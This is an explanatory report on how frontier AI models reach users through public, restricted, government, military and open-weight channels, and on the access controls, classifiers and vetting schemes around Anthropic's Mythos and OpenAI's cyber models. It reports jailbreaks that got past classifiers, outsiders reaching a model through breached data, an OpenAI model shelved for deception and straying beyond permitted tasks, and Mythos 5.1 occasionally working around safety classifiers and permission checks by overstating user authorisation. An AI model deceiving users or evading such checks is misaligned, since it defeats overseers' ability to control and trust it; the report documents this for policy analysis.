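# Deployment channels for frontier AI models: government, military and commercial access and their safety trade-offs

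## What a deployment channel is and who controls what in each

A deployment channel is a route by which users reach an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is defined by who may use the model, where the model runs, what terms apply and who can monitor its use. This report covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

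The same model can be available through several channels at once. A student may use it through a phone app, a bank through a cloud provider, a civil servant through a government platform, and an intelligence analyst through a classified network, which carries secret information and has no connection to the public internet. The developer can check the student's requests for misuse and close the account, but it may be unable to do either for the analyst. Most of the documented cases are American, including almost all of the military ones.

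The developer's own staff use a model before it reaches any of these channels. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and possibly never anywhere else. In this report, a channel begins where a model leaves the company.

### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help, and without the developer knowing. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, bases an argument on the fact that weights are both information, which people can copy, inspect and pass on, and a tool, which on the right computer can write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore sell use of the model without handing over the weights.

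Frontier models are usually deployed through hosted access. The model stays on servers that the user does not control, and the user reaches it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets the user's software send requests and receive answers. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) defines hosted access as an arrangement in which users lack "direct possession of the model" and which makes it possible to restrict access and monitor use.

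Hosting matters for safety because it supports two kinds of control. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what. The developer can vet customers, cap the number of requests, watch for violations, block an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Modification controls stop the user from removing those limits. Once a copy runs on the user's own hardware, the developer loses most of these controls. It can still choose its customers and issue a licence key that expires, but as Shevlane points out, it cannot directly monitor use, and the user may be able to retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

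A developer cannot take back an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, after publishing it. Partial releases tend to fail as a way of keeping some control. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive answers and so released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users found a substitute for the missing code online and could use the model fully, while the rest could not use it at all.

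Between hosting a model and giving it away lie two arrangements that matter a good deal in what follows.

One channel is cloud resale, in which a customer buys access to the model from a cloud company that runs its own copy. On Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the developer delivers its software and AWS copies it into accounts that only AWS staff operate. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs, customers' requests or the model's answers. The customer still doesn't hold the weights, but the cloud company monitors use instead of the developer.

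Developers have since used their terms to regain some of that visibility. Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules apply to certain of its models, including Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on every cloud that offers them. By default, Anthropic requires that requests to these models and their answers be kept for at least 30 days. Bedrock customers cannot call some models until they switch on a setting that, according to AWS's *Data retention* page, has AWS keep their data and share it with the developer. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, anyone whose service gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's approval first.

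In the other arrangement, the developer gives a copy of the model to the customer or the customer's contractor. The best-documented case is Anthropic's supply of Claude to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration and recent court papers call the Department of War). Anthropic sued the department in 2026, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the arrangement. After supplying the model, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. The deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

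This arrangement is not inevitable with a military customer, because a developer can keep some control over its model even on a classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract for classified work under which the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. This is OpenAI's own account, published while it was defending the deal.

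### Three layers of protection

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and other developers' public products work along broadly similar lines.

First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which leads it to refuse some requests. Second, real-time safeguards check activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that score requests or answers for signs of misuse. Third, customers must agree to the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what they may do, to get access.

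Protections built for the general public can hinder legitimate specialists. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access to suit its work.

Anthropic makes a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and each layer is different for these models. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. As of January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations,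 for instance, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot technically enforce those two prohibitions or directly see whether the Pentagon follows them.

The layers need different things to work. The effects of training are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model keeps them, at least until someone retrains it. A classifier's usefulness depends on having someone who reads its output and is free to act on it. A usage policy needs someone who can notice a breach. On Claude Gov, both the monitoring and the policy depend on the customer.

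### The channels compared

The table sets the channels side by side. The military channel takes two rows because the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements differ so much.

| Channel | Who can see requests | Who can change the model | Who can cut off access | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The developer; through a cloud reseller, the reseller, and the developer only for some models | The developer | The developer or the reseller | Anyone can try the model, within the developer's terms |
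| Restricted programme | The developer, and any cloud company that hosts the model | The developer | The developer | Approved partners, and testers whom the developer admits |
| Civilian government | The agency and the host; the developer's view depends on the contract | The developer, through updates | The agency, the platform or the developer | Government security reviewers |
| Military or classified network, copy handed over | The customer, not the developer | Nobody remotely; the developer can offer a replacement | The customer | The Pentagon and cloud providers, who test each new model |
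| Military or classified network, developer-run cloud | The customer; the developer through its classifiers and cleared staff | The developer | The customer; the developer, by ending the contract after a breach | OpenAI's announcement names nobody |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Any user | Nobody | Anyone can examine the model; nobody can see all its uses |

A restricted programme releases a model only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 this way. Governments outside the United States have also gained access through such programmes. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber-defence access for Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and European Union institutions.

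Civilian agencies can quickly stop using a vendor's models. In February 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, announced the same day that it was suspending every Anthropic model on its USAi platform.

The last column combines checking the model with checking how people use it, though a channel can allow one without the other. Open weights are the extreme case, because a researcher anywhere can examine the model's internals but nobody can count how many people are using it to write malware. With a public product, outsiders can test the model's behaviour only through the interface that ordinary users get, and OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". On a classified network, the public can check neither the model nor its use.

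### How developers came to government work

Shevlane used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it, and cited OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. OpenAI approved users, reviewed the applications that other companies built on the model, and classified uses as generally safe, forbidden or needing a case-by-case decision. On November 9, 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead.

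An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate who gets access, and that developers could use the same controls against the powerful, for example by refusing access to governments that want AI for political repression. In this argument, governments are regulators and possible abusers of AI, but within a few years they were also large customers.

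In 2018, after employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to help weapons systems identify targets, Google left the project and published AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons designed to hurt people or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. OpenAI's usage policy also prohibited use for "military and warfare".

OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses first, when it rewrote its policy page on January 10, 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change two days later. A ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons" remained. In its changelog, OpenAI gives the same date but describes the revision only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. A spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted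 to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University, observed that a ban on weapons alone leaves room to support military operations in every other way. It is unclear how much changed in practice, because OpenAI had declined the year before to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban.

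In a 2026 statement, Anthropic said it had supported the US military since June 2024 (the court order gives only the year) and described itself as the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two Claude models were available to US intelligence agencies through AWS, and that selected agencies had contractual exceptions to the usage policy. The exceptions allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* reported that Claude would also run on a system belonging to the defence software company Palantir, rated Impact Level 6. On the Pentagon's scale for the sensitivity of the data a cloud service may handle, levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified material and level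 6 covers secret material.

Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance on February 4, 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) confirms that the old wording was gone. Google does not mention the pledge in its own post, *Responsible AI*. It refers to global competition for AI leadership and says that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

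The Pentagon began using Claude Gov the following month, through Anthropic's partners. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the figure indicates little about how much work followed. Civilian access followed in August, when Anthropic offered its models to all three branches of the federal government. The court order calls the product in that deal Claude Gov, but Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* calls it Claude for Government, a service for sensitive but unclassified work. The developer's own name for its product is more reliable.

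By the end of 2025, all four companies had Pentagon agreements, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over whether to remove Claude's remaining usage limits.

Structured access through the cloud, the form Shevlane thought most effective, lets a developer choose its users and monitor what they do. A developer that gives a government customer a copy of the model can still choose its users but can no longer monitor them, as Shevlane warned of local copies in general. A developer may know almost nothing about a member of the public beyond an email address and a payment card, but still have a record of what that person asked. An analyst on a classified network has been through a background investigation, but the developer may see nothing of what the analyst does with the model. A user is overseen only if their identity is known and someone else can inspect and stop their use. The Pentagon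 may do this for its own analysts, but then the customer is overseeing itself. A channel with fewer and better-known users may therefore not have more oversight.

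## Deciding whether to release a model to everyone, to selected users or to no one

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to decide which of these channels the model is fit for. It first measures how much damage the model could help someone do without safeguards, then estimates how much of that danger the safeguards would remove. Next it considers who would benefit most from early access. On that basis it chooses a channel and sets the conditions for giving more people access.

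Anthropic went through all five steps with Claude Mythos in 2026 and published enough for outsiders to check parts of its reasoning. Mythos is a line of general-purpose models that are unusually good at breaking into software. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the first one. In June, it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards blocking its most dangerous abilities.

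### Measuring what the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, for example to take control of a computer. Until recently, only a small number of experts could find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them.

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a computer.

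Anecdotes like these don't show how far ahead of other models Mythos was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5, is a better source. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. This one compares both Mythos models with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic was then selling to the public.

| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
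|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw that crashes the program, with no hints | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Use such a flaw to write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full exploit of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Build a working exploit from a known crash | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

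Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, but it could hardly ever turn a Firefox crash into a working exploit, which Mythos 5 did in 221 of 250 attempts. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers need exploits, so releasing Opus 4.8 but not Mythos 5 to the public keeps a good part of the defensive value. Some defensive value is still lost, because security teams also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious.

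The Firefox result is also the one sceptics attacked most effectively. The test starts from crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, had found, and it runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. With those two removed, the model gained full control in fewer than 5% of attempts. In a separate test, all eight open-source models, including a small one that was very cheap to run, identified one of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised.

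Anthropic's other tests partly address this. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities and leaves the main protections switched on, so two easy bugs cannot account for the result. OSS-Fuzz gives the model fully patched software and no hint about where to look. Mythos leads on both, but by less than on Firefox. The small models' success with one flaw is weak evidence that they could search an operating system and find many. Mythos Preview seems to have been a large step forward in writing exploits, but its improvement in finding flaws seems smaller than the April announcement suggests.

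Outside testing also suggests that the danger is limited. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos 5 attack simulated company networks. On one, the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts. On a harder one, with basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine, it got as far as step 21 of 23 in an attack that no model has completed. Nobody was actively defending either network. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small, poorly secured company networks once it is inside them.

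Developers also set formal thresholds in advance, which are supposed to tie test results to precautions. Anthropic's framework has two tiers of cyber risk, and the upper one is for models that can run whole operations alone and invent new methods of attack. Mythos 5 fell into the lower tier, but Anthropic restricted it anyway because its scores were high enough to cause concern.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the company's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It blocked most biology requests on the public version. In one exercise, six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. The teams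 had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the model can substitute for some scarce expertise.

### Estimating what safeguards remove

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version, on June 9, 2026 together with Mythos 5. The two have the same weights but different safeguards.

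Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for work on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or building frontier AI models, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If they flag a request in the app, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers it instead, and the app tells the user which model replied. Customers who build software on Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover to Opus 4.8.

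The safety argument for Fable is that if Opus 4.8, which is already public, handles every dangerous request, Fable gives attackers nothing they could not already get. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers caught nearly everything, including 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. But they flagged those attempts after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some of the work by then.

Those figures come from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all forbidden tasks at once. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Testers at UK AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours, and about two days later they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. When Anthropic released the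 model, the testers were still working and had not yet got it to complete a long task reliably.

Anthropic expected that the classifiers could be broken, but only after several days of continuous attack by top experts, which would give it time to notice and respond. A jailbreak soon tested that estimate and prompted the US export controls that took both models offline in June. They returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

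Classifiers also don't prevent misuse by someone who steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by theft. That risk remains even if the company restricts who may buy the model or keeps it for internal use.

Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards too broad so that it could launch sooner, and accepted that they would catch harmless requests from ordinary users. A biologist with an innocent question usually got the weaker model. Anthropic has since revised the biology safeguards to reduce these false alarms. A developer that can only roughly estimate the danger will tend to block too much at first, then narrow the block as it sees what people ask.

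### Who gets access first, and when it widens

Anthropic argued for restricting Mythos Preview because it expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to build equally capable models before long. If the organisations that maintain important software had the model first, they could repair that software before attackers had anything similar.

The first users therefore included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, runs much of the internet, and volunteers maintain a lot of it.

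Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell models of that class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try those safeguards on a less risky Opus model. Anthropic did not specify in the announcement how good the safeguards had to be, and it would decide for itself whether they were good enough.

In early June Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

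That speed is compatible with the April conditions, since Anthropic had said it would release once its safeguards were ready, and the public did not get the cyber abilities that had caused the alarm. But a developer can easily declare a condition met if it has no numerical threshold, especially when the developer has a product to sell. A stricter condition might have required UK AISI to finish its tests before the release.

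On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced the single restricted group with three access tiers, and security teams apply for the one that fits their work. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier. The tiers cover Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos.

The scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* suggest why the company now restricts a set of abilities across several models. On CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skills, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released in September to approved users only. Opus 5.5 also led 81.3% to 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities. A model from Anthropic's ordinary product line had overtaken a restricted one, so restricting Mythos models alone no longer kept the ability from the public.

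The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply for cybersecurity or biomedical work. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench. In most Claude apps, flagged biology requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 5, while flagged cyber requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. The comparative argument therefore still holds for cyber requests, because the public gets roughly the help it already had in May.

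### Did defenders get a head start?

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start only if they use the time to fix flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. The security firm VulnCheck has tracked the ledger, first in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and later in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). The counts below come from both, except the number of reported flaws, which comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

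| | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In two months, the models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, and 15 more fixes had been recorded in the ledger.

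The ledger probably undercounts the repairs. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a newer count from Anthropic of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. Either maintainers sped up sharply in November or the ledger was out of date. By both counts, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no confirmed patch nearly eight months after the launch.

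Human labor limits how quickly flaws found by AI models can be fixed. A reviewer has to check that each possible flaw is real before it goes to a maintainer, who then has to write, test and release a repair. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it cannot validate findings as fast as its models produce them. According to the dashboard figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), reviewers had checked 5,008 candidates by August 26 and 6,376 by November 2, an average of about 20 a day between those dates. At that pace, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new.

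Reviewers confirmed that 6,009 of the 6,376 candidate bugs they checked were real, or 94.2%, though VulnCheck questions how Anthropic counts duplicates and withdrawn reports in that rate. There is more disagreement about severity. Patrick Garrity, who does VulnCheck's counting, found that Mythos rated about 90% of its bugs as highly severe, while maintainers put the share closer to 60%.

Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, launched in October, may speed up reporting by sending out findings that no person has reviewed, but this leaves maintainers to check them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, found the same concern among security experts when Anthropic widened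 access that month. They thought faster discovery helps, but that progress is limited by how quickly vulnerabilities can be fixed.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own dashboard and found that some of it holds up and some rests on a misreading. The criticism is harsher than its evidence supports in one respect, because outsiders can see only the open-source findings. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the repair isn't publicly recorded, so outsiders can't tell whether the partners have repaired thousands of the 10,000 flaws they found or only a few.

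The visible cases suggest that owners of software repair it much faster than outsiders can get it repaired. Two weeks after the launch, Mozilla announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, more than the whole ledger listed as fixed by November. Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though that figure includes work not done with Mythos. A company with paid engineers and control over its own code can use a head start. Glasswing has had only a small effect on open-source software because overloaded volunteers mostly cannot use one.

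VulnCheck also counts 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers have exploited two of these vulnerabilities. Garrity considers these numbers underwhelming. It is hard to tell whether attackers have exploited so few because the flaws are unimportant or because defenders fixed them first.

A head start also depends on keeping attackers out while it lasts. Some unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and rival developers were working on similar abilities throughout. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to apply a 30-day disclosure period to serious flaws. Usually, whoever finds a flaw may publish the details when such a period ends, even if no fix exists. That would put pressure on slow maintainers, but at the current rate of repair it could also expose many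 unfixed flaws.

### Releasing a model to no one

Limiting Mythos to selected users made sense because the danger came from what people might do with it. OpenAI faced a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

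Vetting users does little about a fault like deception. An honest bank using a deceptive model is still at risk, probably more than a casual user, because it will connect the model to more important systems. A restricted programme would expose fewer people to the problem and might help OpenAI study it, but the model would be no safer for those who used it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

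Alignment tests don't produce a simple pass or fail, however. Anthropic found some behaviour of the same kind in Mythos 5.1 but still released the model in September. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored internally, the model had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, which matters more in a product with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 better behaved overall than Mythos 5, which it was already offering. Each company still decides for itself how rare such behaviour must be before a release is acceptable.

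A developer that holds back a model may still learn something from it that is dangerous to publish. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

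Glasswing's approach would not work here because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which no maintainer can patch. Everyone who relies on the affected methods has to switch to different ones. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on other mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Less well-staffed organisations will presumably need longer, and the findings would be useful to an attacker until they have switched.

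The companies defend the research itself by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to respond, and that stopping would not prevent adversaries from finding them too. This is also the argument for Glasswing, and in both cases the extra time helps only to the extent that defenders use it.

Secrecy makes the cryptography decision much harder for outsiders to assess than Glasswing, where VulnCheck could count repairs and dispute Anthropic's account of them. The joint statement does not name any affected algorithm, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that such knowledge is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. The official descriptions of the danger are also hard to reconcile. On December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant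 threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

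## Checking who the users are and keeping others out

A developer that restricts a model has to tell legitimate users from everyone else. At first, Anthropic chose its users itself. For the June expansion of Project Glasswing, it picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each one also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. A company can hand-pick 200 partners, but not every security team that might need the model. Anthropic and OpenAI now both take applications.

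### Two admission schemes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for the three access tiers the company introduced in October. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money. Every tier includes Mythos, with safeguards adjusted to the tier. An independent researcher on a paid plan can therefore apply for a line of models that only about 50 organisations could use in April.

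OpenAI's scheme is called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, though access to the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

OpenAI's Red tier unlocks far more than its Blue tier. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complete requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue still helps with routine defensive work that the filters would otherwise block, but preventing misuse of the most dangerous capabilities depends mostly on whom OpenAI admits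 to Red.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Lowest tier only | Lower tier only, and only adults |
| Identity | Government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number | Government ID; organisations also give basic business information |
| Evidence of security work | A description for Defense Access; certifications, accreditations or test reports for Red Team Access; proof of authority to test critical systems for Specialized Access | A description of the applicant's capabilities and planned defensive work, plus anything else OpenAI requests |
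| Account security | Multi-factor login and short-lived keys, with stricter rules for higher tiers | A physical security key for individuals; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Number of users | No default limit, 75 or 25, depending on the tier | Administrators switch on approved users and projects |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed; OpenAI refers firms to a partner programme |
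| Target for a decision | Two days, two weeks or none, depending on the tier | None given |

### What the companies check and what they take on trust

Anthropic can check some of this evidence itself. It asks applicants for links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation in its own name or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

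Other answers depend on the applicant's honesty. Organisations applying for Red Team Access declare that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. In-house teams also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic enforces some of its security rules technically by keeping a workspace on its developer platform inactive until its settings comply, but it has no equivalent control for background checks.

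OpenAI's participant terms, printed in English on its Albanian-language page *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, require customers to guarantee that their answers to the company's questions are true and to report any changes. A false answer is a breach of contract, and the customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its credentials. These terms give honest companies a strong reason to supervise their staff, but do much less to deter someone already planning a crime. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to "prevent all potential misuse".

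Another gap is that verifying an organisation does not verify each person in it. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), an analyst pointed out that an earlier OpenAI identity check verified organisations rather than individual users. Anthropic's scheme only partly closes this gap. Anthropic verifies the person who applies, but an administrator can then add colleagues without a new application. In the upper two tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application.

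Some genuine security organisations will still be refused access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal, including the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or that a government forces an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, although it has supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon. In April, before these rules existed, Anthropic turned down a request for Mythos from a member of a Chinese think tank, The New York Times reported. US officials believed the Chinese government was behind the request, but China's embassy in Washington denied any government connection.

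The US government takes part in reviewing every new application for Specialized Access, but Glasswing members did not need fresh approval for current models.

Both companies restrict how approved customers share access, because a customer who resells it decides who else gets the model. OpenAI bans Daybreak users from reselling access or building it into products for others. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a client's behalf if the client never prompts the model and receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

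Since both companies host their models, they can also revoke access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access under the programme in every workspace until it is back under the limit. OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund.

### How outsiders get in

A few people outside the programme gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg News. They reportedly used information from a data breach at another company. Stricter checks on applicants would not have stopped them, because they had not applied. Preventing this kind of access requires account security, which helps explain why both schemes now have detailed rules on keys and logins. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical key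 with credentials that can't be copied to another device. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys even in its lowest tier.

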